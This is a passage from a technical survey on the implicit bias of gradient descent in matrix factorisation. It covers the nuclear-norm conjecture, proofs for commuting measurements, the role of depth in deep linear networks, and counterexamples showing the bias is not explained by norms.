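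### The proof for commuting measurements

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for X₀ = I when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. In that case the flow has an explicit solution,

X(t) = e^S X(0) e^S,  with S = s₁A₁ + … + s_mA_m,

where sᵢ is minus the integral of the error rᵢ up to time t. To check this, note that dS/dt = −R. Since R and S commute, the derivative of e^S is −Re^S, and the product rule gives back the equation for dX/dt.

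Symmetric matrices that commute share a set of eigenvectors. If training starts at αI, X keeps these eigenvectors and only its eigenvalues change. In this basis the problem is diagonal, like the example with two weights.

Now define M = 2S/ln(1/α) at the end of training. M is also a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. If its eigenvalues are μ₁, μ₂, …, the corresponding eigenvalues of X are

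λₖ = α^(1−μₖ).

Let α go to zero. If λₖ approaches a positive number, μₖ must approach 1, because otherwise the power would go to zero or infinity. If λₖ approaches zero, μₖ is below 1 once α is small enough. So in the limit, no eigenvalue of M is above 1, and those corresponding to the nonzero eigenvalues of X̂ equal 1.

These are the optimality conditions for the smallest trace. Let Z be any other positive semidefinite matrix that fits the data. Since M is a weighted sum of the Aᵢ, and Z and X̂ give the same measurements, ⟨M, Z⟩ = ⟨M, X̂⟩. In the limit, ⟨M, X̂⟩ equals the trace of X̂, and ⟨M, Z⟩ is at most the trace of Z because no eigenvalue of M is above 1. So the trace of X̂ is at most that of Z.

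In the example, M has eigenvalues ½ and 1. The formula gives w₁ ≈ α^(1/2) and w₂ ≈ α⁰ = 1, which matches the direct calculation.

The proof doesn't depend on how the errors rᵢ change over time, so it holds for any sequence of infinitely small steps of this form that reaches zero loss, including steps that each use only some of the measurements. It doesn't extend to finite steps, because they leave the curved surface formed by the matrices e^S X(0) e^S. In ordinary least squares, gradient descent stays in the span of the data however large the steps are, because that span is flat.

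Wu and Rebeschini (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent*, extend the theorem to any positive α. With commuting measurements and a start at αI, the end point minimises

Σ [(ln(1/α) − 1)λₖ + λₖ ln λₖ]

over the eigenvalues λₖ of the fitting matrices. For small α the first term dominates, and it is a multiple of the nuclear norm. (Larger initial weights change the bias.) A formula of this kind exists because gradient flow on the factors is equivalent to a flow on X with a different measure of distance, known as a mirror flow. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) shows that this equivalence holds for a whole class of "commuting" parametrisations.

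### What goes wrong without commuting

Few practical measurements commute. Chou and colleagues point out that at most n linearly independent n by n measurement matrices can commute with one another, while recovering even a rank-one matrix takes at least 2n − 1 measurements. In matrix completion with a symmetric matrix, the measurements of two different entries commute only if neither the entries nor their mirror images share a row or column. But one entry provides information about another through shared rows and columns.

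When the measurements do not commute, the order of the steps matters because e^A e^B generally differs from e^(A+B). The solution is then a long product of exponentials, one for each moment of training, that no longer simplifies to a single e^S. Alternating between two directions can also produce movement in a third, just as a driver can shift a car sideways by steering back and forth. A loop of small steps of size ε along A₁, A₂, −A₁ and −A₂ moves X a distance of order ε² in a direction given by A₁A₂ − A₂A₁. Even with two measurements, such loops can usually bring X close to any positive semidefinite matrix, so a general proof must take into account how the errors evolve.

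Gunasekar and colleagues still expected the conjecture to hold, because it takes about 1/ε² of these loops to move a noticeable distance, and the errors during real training change much more smoothly than such looping would require. They expected the extra terms to become negligible as the initial weights go to zero, and their numerical checks were consistent with this.

The theorem also holds in some cases where the measurements don't commute. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) proves it for completion problems in which the observed entries form separate, completely filled blocks. An example is a 3 by 3 matrix whose known entries are the four in the top left 2 by 2 block and the one at the bottom right. Like Gunasekar and colleagues, Bai, Zhao and Zhang assume that the end points converge and fit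 the data.

### The experiments

The first experimental evidence for the conjecture came from planted matrices, where the experimenters choose X and then try to recover it from random measurements. Gunasekar and colleagues used 50 by 50 symmetric matrices, which have 1,275 free entries. They took 300 measurements of a rank-2 matrix, 300 of a matrix with gradually decaying singular values, and only 25 of a rank-2 matrix, far too few to recover it.

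With 300 measurements, gradient descent on a full-size U reconstructed both matrices well when the steps and initial weights were small. Gradient descent on X itself fitted the measurements equally well but gave poor reconstructions. When gradient descent on a smaller U started from factors of one of these poor solutions, it ended at another poor solution. Good reconstruction therefore depends on the starting point as well as the factorisation.

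In all three problems, the nuclear norm of the solution was almost the smallest possible when U started with a Frobenius norm of 10⁻⁴ and the step size was 10⁻³. This included the problem with 25 measurements, where the planted matrix could not be recovered.

They also tested MovieLens 100k, a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The ratings matrix is not symmetric, so they used a product UVᵀ with no limit on its rank. They held out ten ratings per user for testing and trained until the model fitted the remaining ratings almost exactly.

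| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on U and V | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on X | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors came within 6% of the minimum nuclear norm, while descent on X ended at about two and a half times the minimum. Descent on X does badly on the test ratings because it never changes the unobserved entries. More surprisingly, gradient descent on the factors predicted the test ratings better than the solution of least nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues included the test errors only to show that the bias is useful, and they called this run a coarse approximation of gradient flow. One such run is weak evidence, but it leaves open the possibility that gradient descent favours some other property that suits the data better than a small nuclear norm does.

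The most systematic test was a grid search over completion problems for 3 by 3 positive semidefinite matrices. Such a matrix has six free entries, and there are 15 ways to observe four of them. For each way, the experimenters gave the observed entries every combination of ten values between −1 and 1, which made 150,000 problems, and discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion. They solved the flow numerically from random initial weights. When U started with norm 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, most solutions had close to the smallest possible nuclear norm, and the largest deviations could have been numerical error. The solutions were further from the minimum when U started with norm 1.

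The grid search is weaker support for the conjecture than it seems, because it could not have revealed a preference for low rank over small nuclear norm. In three of the 15 patterns the whole diagonal is observed, so every completion has the same trace and the conjecture cannot fail. In the other twelve, a check of each case shows that the completion with the smallest trace also has the lowest possible rank. The earlier 2 by 2 example with unknown entry z shows why the two tend to coincide. That matrix is positive semidefinite only for z ≥ 4, so its trace is smallest at z = 4, where its rank is one.

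In some of the larger experiments, Gunasekar and colleagues found that training reached a nuclear norm clearly above the minimum, even when U started with norm 10⁻⁴. They suggested that the initial weights were still too large, that the numerical solution of the flow was inaccurate, or that the conjecture holds only in a weaker form. They expected the conjecture to prove true, "perhaps with some additional technical conditions or corrections", and considered the evidence strong for at least an approximate version.

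Arora and colleagues later pointed out that the gap appeared when measurements were too few for reliable recovery. They suspected that the solutions with excess nuclear norm had lower effective rank, which the original plots did not show. Wu and Rebeschini found this pattern in simulations with non-commuting measurements. When measurements were scarce, gradient descent found solutions with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm than mirror descent, which provably approaches the smallest nuclear norm.

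### Many well-spread measurements

Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, replaced the commuting condition with one that random measurements satisfy. The restricted isometry property of rank k and constant δ requires that, for every matrix X of rank at most k,

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²,

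where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The measurements thus roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and no such matrix can be large without affecting them.

Suppose the true matrix X* has rank r and largest eigenvalue 1, and let κ be the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The theorem requires the property for rank 4r, with δ below a small constant times 1/(κ³√r ln²n). If κ is fixed, about nr² random measurements are enough, up to logarithmic factors. U starts at α times an orthogonal matrix, and the step size η is finite, at most a small multiple of δ. After about κ ln(n/α)/η steps, the squared error ‖UUᵀ − X*‖² is at most of order α√n/κ². Reducing α can make this error as small as desired, without knowledge of r.

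This bound holds until a time that grows like 1/√α, so with small initial weights, training doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The bound does not cover training that continues forever, which is the case the conjecture is about.

The proof starts from the case of unlimited random measurements, where a step of gradient descent becomes

U → U − η(UUᵀ − X*)U,

with step size η. The term X*U makes U grow along the eigenvectors of X*, and nothing makes it grow in other directions. With fewer measurements, UUᵀ − X* is replaced by a noisy version of itself. The restricted isometry property keeps the noise small as long as UUᵀ is close to low rank, and as long as the noise is small, UUᵀ stays close to low rank.

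This argument requires U to reach X* before the unwanted directions grow much. When r = 1, the part of U along X* grows by a factor of at least 1 + η/3 per step until it reaches half its final size. The rest grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2ηδ per step, plus a small contribution from the first part. With δ = 0.01, these bounds on the growth rates are about 0.33η and 0.02η. The factorisation matters because it multiplies the noise by U, so the noise has little effect in directions where U is small, whereas gradient descent on X would add the noise directly.

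In the commuting proof, by contrast, the measurements alone determine a surface that X cannot leave, whatever the values yᵢ are. There seems to be no such surface for random measurements. Li and colleagues show that X stays close to the matrices of rank at most r, where r depends on the true matrix and not on the particular measurements.

Their conditions are probably stronger than necessary. Minimising the nuclear norm directly recovers X* whenever δ is below a fixed constant, and Li and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent does too. According to Chou and colleagues, later work extended the result to products W₂W₁ with random initial weights, but it is still unclear whether the dependence on κ and r² is needed.

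The same method applies to one kind of nonlinear network. Let the hidden units compute the squares of their inputs and let the output be their sum. If the columns of U are the weights of the hidden units, then

f(x) = (u₁ᵀx)² + … + (uₙᵀx)² = ⟨xxᵀ, UUᵀ⟩,

so each training example x is a measurement with the matrix xxᵀ. These matrices do not satisfy the restricted isometry property, and Li and colleagues had to modify gradient descent slightly. For inputs from a normal distribution and targets from a network with r hidden units, they prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to nr⁵κ⁶, up to logarithmic factors. For small r and κ this is far below the n² weights of the network.

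Li and colleagues presented their theorem as a proof of the conjecture under the restricted isometry property, since X* is then the fitting matrix of least nuclear norm. The property also makes X* the fitting matrix of least rank. If another matrix of rank at most r gave the same measurements, its difference from X* would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero, which the property rules out. Arora and colleagues therefore concluded that the theorem leaves open whether gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm or favours low rank in some other way.

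A test has to use problems where the two descriptions differ. The 2 by 2 example is one if the model is UVᵀ instead of UUᵀ, because z can then take any value. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) concludes from problems of this type that minimising rank is the more useful description.

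## What does extra depth change?

Extra layers change how gradient descent moves among the linear maps a network can represent, but not which maps those are. In a deeper network, large singular values grow faster relative to small ones. When few entries of a low-rank matrix are observed, factorisations with three or four factors recover the matrix better than those with two. Yet the strongest theorem about the end point of training gives the same result for every depth.

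### An equation for the product matrix

Gradient descent updates the layers separately, so two networks with the same product matrix W = W_N ⋯ W₁ but different layers generally move differently. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, showed that balanced weights remove this ambiguity. Under gradient flow, the product matrix then follows an equation of its own,

dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) ∇L(W) (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N),

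where j runs from 1 to N and ∇L(W) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix. The individual layers no longer appear.

To derive the equation, let P be the product of the layers above layer j, and Q the product of those below. The gradient for layer j is Pᵀ∇L(W)Qᵀ, so by the product rule the change in that layer contributes −PPᵀ∇L(W)QᵀQ to dW/dt. Balanced layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the singular vectors of adjacent layers align, so each layer's nonzero singular values are the N-th roots of those of W. P contains N − j layers and Q contains j − 1, so PPᵀ = (WWᵀ)^((N−j)/N) and QᵀQ = (WᵀW)^((j−1)/N). Summing the N contributions gives the equation with its terms in reverse order.

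Small random weights are nearly balanced, and because gradient flow conserves the imbalance, it becomes negligible as the weights grow. Arora, Cohen and Hazan checked the approximation on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor readings of 128 features each. They trained networks with two and three weight matrices from small random weights, ran the equation in finite steps on a single matrix, and found that the training curves closely matched. Hidden layers with 1 unit and with 100 units also gave similar curves, as expected, since the equation does not depend on width.

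### Depth as a preconditioner

With N = 1 the equation is ordinary gradient flow. With more layers, the gradient is first multiplied by a matrix that depends on W. In optimisation such a matrix is called a preconditioner. Its effect is simplest to see in terms of the modes of W: the component of the gradient along u_r v_sᵀ is multiplied by

Σⱼ σ_r^(2(N−j)/N) σ_s^(2(j−1)/N).

For N = 2, this factor is σ_r + σ_s. If W has singular values 1 and 0.01, the two-layer network doubles the component of the gradient along the strong mode u₁v₁ᵀ and multiplies the component along the weak mode u₂v₂ᵀ by 0.02. It multiplies the mixed components, which rotate the singular vectors, by 1.01.

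It may seem odd for an optimiser to favour directions in which W is already large. But training usually starts near zero, so W is also roughly the total movement so far. Arora, Cohen and Hazan therefore interpret the preconditioner as a kind of momentum. This is clearest when the network has a single output and W is a row vector w. The equation becomes

dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/N) (∇L + (N − 1)Π∇L),

where Π projects onto the direction of w. The first factor acts as a step size that grows with distance from the origin, and the second term multiplies the part of the gradient along w by N in total.

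Chou and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. Writing a matrix as a product can change how distances between matrices are measured, which changes the gradient. In an 11 by 11 completion problem in *Depth Without the Magic* (2021), ordinary gradient descent changes the unobserved entries with as few as two factors. Natural gradient descent rescales the gradient to cancel the effect of the parametrisation. According to *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026), natural gradient flow on a deep factorisation leaves the unobserved entries unchanged under certain conditions, as if there were no factorisation. The bias therefore comes from depth and ordinary gradient descent together.

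### Why no added penalty has the same effect

Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved that no change to the loss, including adding a penalty on w, makes gradient flow on a single-layer model follow the same path as on a deep one. Their theorem covers networks with one output and more than two layers, for any loss whose gradient is continuous near w = 0 and nonzero at w = 0.

If such a modified loss existed, the right-hand side of the equation for dw/dt would be minus the gradient of that loss, so its line integral around any closed loop would be zero. Finding one loop where the integral is not zero is therefore enough to show that no such loss exists.

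Suppose that ∇L is a constant unit vector e and N = 3. On the straight line from −e to e through the origin, ∇L is parallel to w, so the preconditioned gradient has length 3‖w‖^(4/3) and its integral is 18/7, or about 2.57. On the way back from e to −e along a semicircle of radius 1, the extra term points along w, at right angles to the path, and contributes nothing, so the integral is −2. The total is about 0.57. A gradient's integral around a closed loop must be zero, so the preconditioned gradient is not the gradient of any function. The general proof uses a similar loop, small enough for ∇L to be almost constant.

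With two layers and a linear loss L = w·u, the integral around the same loop is exactly zero, because the preconditioned gradient is the gradient of ‖w‖(w·u). This is why the theorem excludes N = 2 unless the loss satisfies further conditions. Cohen and Razin state a version for matrices.

The theorem describes only the path of training, so it leaves open whether training ends at the data-fitting solution that minimises some function. When the measurements commute, training does end at such a solution in the limit of small initial weights, even though its path is not gradient flow on any penalised loss.

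### Can more layers make training faster?

Saxe and colleagues, using squared error, found that depth slows training modestly. Arora, Cohen and Hazan found that it can also speed training up. The results differ because the speed-up appears with other losses, such as the fourth power of the error.

The loss ¼(w₁ − 10)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴ has two weights with targets 10 and 1. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a weight's error Δ by 1 − ηΔ². If both weights start at zero, the first diverges when η exceeds 0.02. With η = 0.01, the first weight fits its target in one step, but the second needs about 5,000 steps to reduce its error from 1 to 0.1. The step size has to be small because the loss is steep at the start, but it is then far too small for the flat region around the solution.

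A deep network couples the two weights through the factor ‖w‖^(2−2/N), which is small at the start, where the loss is steep, and large once w₁ has grown. The second weight then takes bigger steps. For a two-layer network and a very large first target y₁, Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived a speed-up of at least y₁/(4ε₁), where ε₁ is the initial size of w₁. With squared error, the speed-up disappears because the curvature is the same everywhere, so the best step size does not change during training.

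Cohen and Razin state the result more generally. When the loss is the p-th power of the error, for any even p above 2, there are regression problems where ordinary gradient descent is slower than the product-matrix equation taken in finite steps. The gap can be any chosen factor, even when each method uses its best step size. The finite-step equation only approximates gradient descent on the layers.

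Arora, Cohen and Hazan found the same pattern on the gas-sensor data when they tuned the step size separately for each depth. Two and three layers trained slightly slower than one with squared error, but much faster with fourth-power error. In the fourth-power case, gradient descent on three layers also beat AdaGrad and AdaDelta, which adapt their step sizes, on a single layer. Adam, another adaptive method, was considerably faster than depth alone, and adding depth to Adam made it faster still.

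Adding layers eventually stops helping. Starting from weights near zero, a four-layer network made visible progress only after about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer network made no visible progress in 100,000. Training is this slow because the product of many small matrices is almost zero, and so is the preconditioned gradient. Cohen and Razin point out that with three or more layers, both the first and second derivatives of the loss are zero at the origin, which makes the saddle point there especially flat.

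Starting each layer near the identity matrix solved this problem, and both deep networks improved at once. But like the orthogonal initialisation of Saxe and colleagues, it weakens the preference for strong modes, because the singular values of the product all start near 1 and the preconditioner scales the gradient almost equally along each mode.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan also tried the idea on a small nonlinear network, a convolutional classifier for MNIST digits. They replaced the matrix in each fully connected layer with a product of two matrices. This added about 15% to the parameter count without letting the network represent any new functions, and it made training considerably faster. They expected the effect to vary between settings, as it does for linear networks.

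### How singular values grow at any depth

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora and colleagues turned from speed to implicit bias. They used the product-matrix equation to find how fast each singular value of W changes:

dσ_r/dt = −N (σ_r²)^(1−1/N) ⟨∇L(W), u_r v_rᵀ⟩.

The negated inner product measures how much the loss would fall if mode r became stronger. The factor multiplying it depends only on the depth and the mode's current strength.

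The proof begins by writing W as the sum of its modes σ_r u_r v_rᵀ and differentiating with respect to time. (For the losses considered, the modes can be chosen to vary smoothly.) Multiplying the result by u_rᵀ on the left and v_r on the right removes the contributions of all other modes. The turning of u_r and v_r also drops out, since a vector of fixed length can only move at right angles to itself. What remains is

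dσ_r/dt = u_rᵀ(dW/dt)v_r.

In the product-matrix equation, the powers of WWᵀ and WᵀW act on u_r and v_r as powers of σ_r. Each of the N terms contributes the same factor, σ_r^(2−2/N), which gives the formula.

The table shows the factor Nσ^(2−2/N) for a weak and a strong mode.

| Depth N | Factor at σ = 0.01 | Factor at σ = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0065 | 3 | 464 |
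| 4 | 0.004 | 4 | 1,000 |

If one mode's singular value is 100 times another's and the loss gradient is equally large along both, gradient descent strengthens the two modes equally fast in a single matrix. In a product of three matrices, it strengthens the larger mode 464 times as fast. This ratio approaches 10,000 as the depth increases further.

This generalises the equation of Saxe and colleagues. For squared error with whitened inputs, −∇L(W) = C − W. If the singular vectors of W are also the modes of C, the inner product is s − σ, and the formula becomes

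dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N)(s − σ),

which is their depth equation with time measured in units of τ. The exponent is the same, but the new version holds for other losses, for inputs that are not white and for problems with missing data, and W need not share any directions with the data. It still requires balanced weights.

The price is that it generally has no closed solution. The inner product depends on the whole of W, including its singular vectors, and these turn during training. One case that can still be analysed in detail is a fully observed target with every layer started at the same multiple of the identity. Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, build on a theorem for this case that covers finite steps and every depth from two upwards. If the target's leading eigenvalues are sufficiently separated from the rest, there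 is a period of training in which the effective rank of W stays close to that of the target's best low-rank approximation. (They measure effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value.)

Arora and colleagues also derived how the singular vectors move when the initial singular values are distinct and nonzero. If the singular vectors of W are not turning at some moment, they must also be singular vectors of the gradient. Otherwise the gradient would have a component along u_r v_sᵀ for two different modes r and s. The preconditioner multiplies this component by a positive number, so W would be changing in a direction that requires its singular vectors to turn.

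This explains how alignment can arise without being assumed, but it doesn't show that alignment must arise, since the singular vectors might keep turning throughout training. In experiments on matrix completion with two factors, Arora and colleagues compared the components of the gradient along single modes of W with the mixed components. While W was changing appreciably, the single-mode components were much larger, so the singular vectors of W and of the gradient were approximately aligned.

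### From a power law to a ceiling

The earlier problem with two weights and a single measurement, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, shows how the growth rates affect the solution. Each weight is now a product of N equal factors and starts at 0.0001. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is twice the gradient with respect to w₁.

As before, w₁ grows half as fast as w₂ with a single factor. With two, it grows only as the square root of w₂ and ends at about 0.01. With three, the growth equation makes w^(−1/3) fall at a constant rate as long as the pull is constant, and w₂^(−1/3) always falls twice as fast as w₁^(−1/3). When w₂^(−1/3) is almost zero, w₁^(−1/3) has fallen by only about half, so w₁ can never exceed eight times its starting value, however large w₂ becomes. It ends at about 0.0007, and with four factors at about 0.0004.

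Arora and colleagues found the same three patterns for matrices when they analyzed a single measurement and assumed that the singular vectors had stopped turning. Two singular values are related linearly at depth one and by a power law at depth two. From depth three on, the weaker one approaches a ceiling as the stronger one grows. Most of the change occurs between depths one and three, and going to depth four adds little.

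### A theorem in which depth makes no difference

When the measurements commute, extra depth does not change what training minimises. Arora and colleagues extended Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem to every depth, for layers that each start at a multiple of the identity. Under the same convergence assumptions, small initial weights again lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The proof at depth two needs only one change. Let α now be the initial value of each eigenvalue of the product matrix. For N ≥ 3, solving the growth equation gives

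λₖ = α(1 − μₖ)^(−N/(N−2)),

where the μₖ are again the eigenvalues of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. The formula differs from the one at depth two, α^(1−μₖ), but as α goes to zero it imposes the same conditions on the μₖ, and the rest of the proof carries over. In the example with two weights, all depths from two upwards approach (0, 1) as the initial weights shrink, but the deeper models are closer to it at any given small starting value.

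The theorem conflicts with a natural guess. If one trains N layers with weight decay, the smallest total penalty for a given product matrix is proportional to the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/N. For N = 2 this is the nuclear norm. For N ≥ 3 it is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm, defined as

(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p) with p < 1,

and for small p the sum inside the brackets is close to the rank. It would be reasonable to expect depth N to favour a small Schatten quasi-norm even without weight decay, with p falling as N rises.

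Arora and colleagues proved that for some commuting measurements, the matrix reached by a deep factorisation is not even a local minimum of any Schatten quasi-norm with p < 1 among the positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data. One example is a 2 by 2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both observed to be 1. If every layer starts at a multiple of the identity, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero and training ends at the identity, whatever the depth. The matrix of ones also fits the data, with singular values 2 and 0 rather than 1 and 1. Both matrices have nuclear norm 2, but for p = 2/3 the sum of the singular values raised to the power p is 2 for the identity and 1.59 for the matrix of ones. Any small symmetric change to the identity's off-diagonal entries lowers this sum, so the identity is not a local minimum.

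### Depth in matrix completion

Unlike in the theorem, extra depth sometimes made a difference in the experiments. Arora and colleagues generated random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and trained products of two, three and four full-size matrices on randomly chosen entries. The step size and the scale of the initial weights were both 0.001. When many entries were observed, all depths recovered the matrix well. When fewer were observed, products of three and four matrices had much smaller errors on the unobserved entries than products of two. The results for three and four matrices were almost the same, as the example with two weights would suggest.

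They then compared these solutions with the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that fits the same entries. With many observed entries, that matrix was the true one, and factorisations of every depth reached it. With few, it differed from the true matrix, and all the factorisations found solutions with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm. These differences were larger for deeper factorisations, whose solutions were also closer to the true matrix.

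Smaller initial weights changed the results for two factors but had no visible effect for three or four. A two-factor experiment whose initial weights seem small may therefore still be some way from the limit of vanishing initial weights, which makes it harder to use as a test of Gunasekar et al.'s conjecture.

Arora and colleagues tracked the singular values during training on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 ratings from MovieLens 100k. In both cases, added depth made small singular values move more slowly and large ones faster, and the final matrices had lower effective rank. The MovieLens result matters because nobody constructed the ratings to have low rank. In the synthetic experiments, the true matrix has exactly the structure that depth favours, so its accurate recovery provides little evidence about data without that structure.

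*Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) reports an even clearer case of depth strengthening the bias towards low rank. A 20 by 20 matrix with only its diagonal observed can be completed at any rank from 1 to 20. Simulations with three factors already showed a strong bias towards low rank, and adding more factors concentrated the results further at low effective rank. The same trend can occur with other losses. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a classification model in which several linear layers follow freely adjustable features, and finds that the effective rank of the model's outputs after long training falls steadily as layers are added.

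### Shared layers

The diagonal problem also helps reconcile the theorem with the experiments. The theorem applies because diagonal measurements commute, yet the simulated networks converged to low-rank solutions that they would never reach if initialized at the identity.

Extra depth matters here because it makes the observed entries share weights. With two factors, the first diagonal entry of W₂W₁ depends only on the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, and the second depends only on the second row and column. Fitting the diagonal thus splits into separate problems, and nothing moves the rows of the product towards a common direction. A third factor in the middle affects every entry, so fitting one changes the others.

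Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, call the second situation coupled and identify it as a main cause of the low-rank bias in deep factorisations. For diagonal observations, Shin and Yun prove that products of three or more matrices are coupled unless they start out diagonal. For a family of initial weights, they also prove that training converges to rank one exactly when it is coupled. The exception for diagonal starts covers multiples of the identity, which lead to the identity matrix at every depth in the 2 by 2 problem. A coupled start with three factors can instead lead to the matrix of ones. Both solutions have the same nuclear norm, so depth can change the solution without contradicting the theorem of Arora and colleagues.

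In most completion problems, some observed entries share a row or column, which couples them even at depth two. But two-factor models depend more than deeper ones on when the entries are added during training. Shin and Yun trained models on a few entries first and added more later. Two-factor models that were uncoupled in the first stage failed to reach low rank in the second, even though training on all the entries from the start would have coupled them. Deeper models did not have this problem.

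Shared layers explain why depth matters for particular patterns of observations, but not what, if anything, training minimises in general. Arora and colleagues had found that when observations are scarce, even two factors reach solutions with lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, so the original conjecture is already in difficulty at depth two. They conjectured that no norm or quasi-norm describes the bias at any depth from two upwards, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* later supported this with completion problems in which every norm grows without limit.

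## Does gradient descent minimise a norm or the rank?

In general, gradient descent minimises neither a norm nor the rank. When a product of matrices starts near zero, no single norm describes where training ends in every problem. Training is better described as a search that raises the product's rank one step at a time. It often ends at a matrix of the lowest rank that can fit the data, but this is not guaranteed.

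The early evidence for Gunasekar and colleagues' nuclear-norm conjecture, which Arora and colleagues doubted, could not show whether gradient descent minimises the norm or the rank, because the solution with the least nuclear norm was usually also the one with the least rank. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) points out a further weakness in experiments with UUᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite. A low-rank positive semidefinite matrix is often the only positive semidefinite matrix that fits its measurements, in which case gradient descent recovers it regardless of any implicit bias.

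### A problem in which norm and rank conflict

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a completion problem in which a small norm and a low rank are incompatible. The matrix is 2 by 2, with first row (x, 1) and second row (1, 0), and x is unobserved. Its singular values always multiply to 1 and differ by |x|, which gives:

| x | Singular values | Effective rank | Nuclear norm |
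|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10.10, 0.10 | 1.06 | 10.20 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 100.02 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is largest. No rank-one matrix fits exactly, because the determinant is −1 for every x. But the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 1/x) has rank one and fits all but one entry, where its error of 1/x vanishes as x grows. A method that minimises a norm must therefore keep x bounded, while minimising rank requires sending x to infinity.

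Let the product matrix during training have rows (x, b) and (c, e). Fitting the data means bringing b and c to 1 and e to 0. The determinant is xe − bc, and its absolute value is the product of the two singular values. In Arora and colleagues' growth equation, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N), where N is the number of layers. With two or more layers the exponent is at least 1, so σ can shrink exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore never changes sign.

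If the determinant xe − bc starts positive, then xe > bc throughout training. Once all three observed entries are within 0.01 of their targets, bc is at least 0.98 and |e| is at most 0.01, so |x| must exceed 98. With errors of 0.001 it must exceed 998, and it goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero.

Every norm then grows without limit too, since by the triangle inequality it is at least a constant times |x|, minus a bounded contribution from the other entries. Razin and Cohen show that the same holds for quasi-norms, including the Schatten quasi-norms. Replacing e with bc/x would make the matrix exactly rank one and change that entry by less than |e|, so the product's distance from the nearest rank-one matrix is smaller than its error on the last entry. With a single weight matrix, however, x keeps its initial value and the determinant passes through zero.

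### How general the example is

The determinant starts positive with probability one half under most common random initialisations. If the entries of a matrix are independent and symmetric about zero, flipping the sign of one row leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the determinant's sign. For a product of square matrices, only one layer needs this property. Making the initial weights smaller does not change the probability, because rescaling them by a positive factor preserves the determinant's sign. When the determinant starts negative, the theorem does not apply and x need not grow.

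The proof also assumes balanced weights and a loss that goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two layers whose product starts at αI, with α between 0 and 1. For other cases they relied on experiments, in which they trained factorisations of several depths by gradient descent. They reduced the step size and the initial weights until further reductions made no visible difference. The unobserved entry grew as the loss fell, from both balanced and unbalanced starts. All the runs first followed the same curve, then left it at different points, after which the growth was weaker. Greater depth, smaller steps and smaller initial weights all strengthened the growth, and the largest change came between two layers and three.

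The observed values need not be 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the off-diagonal entries are both 2 and the observed diagonal entry is 1, as in the small example from the first section. A fitting matrix then has determinant x − 4, so a run with a positive initial determinant can only end at x ≥ 4, where the nuclear norm is at least 5. The smallest possible nuclear norm is 4, at x = 1. The sign of the determinant therefore rules out the solution of least nuclear norm even though nothing diverges. It does not show that training stops at x = 4, where the rank is one.

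This is strong evidence against explaining the bias by norms, but it does not strictly refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues. They stated it for UUᵀ and assumed that training converges to a matrix that fits the data. In the main example, x diverges and no positive semidefinite matrix fits the data.

### Raising the rank one step at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, supplied a mechanism for low rank and a direct counterexample. They studied X = UUᵀ with a full-size U. In matrix completion, let Q hold the remaining error at each observed entry (the target minus the current value) and zeros elsewhere. Gradient flow is then

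dU/dt = QU.

For other losses, Q is minus the gradient with respect to X.

While U is tiny, Q hardly changes, and the part of U along each eigenvector of Q grows like e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others. If U starts small enough, X is almost rank one by the time it is large enough to affect Q. From then on, X follows nearly the path it would take if U had only one column, and it approaches a stationary point of the rank-one problem.

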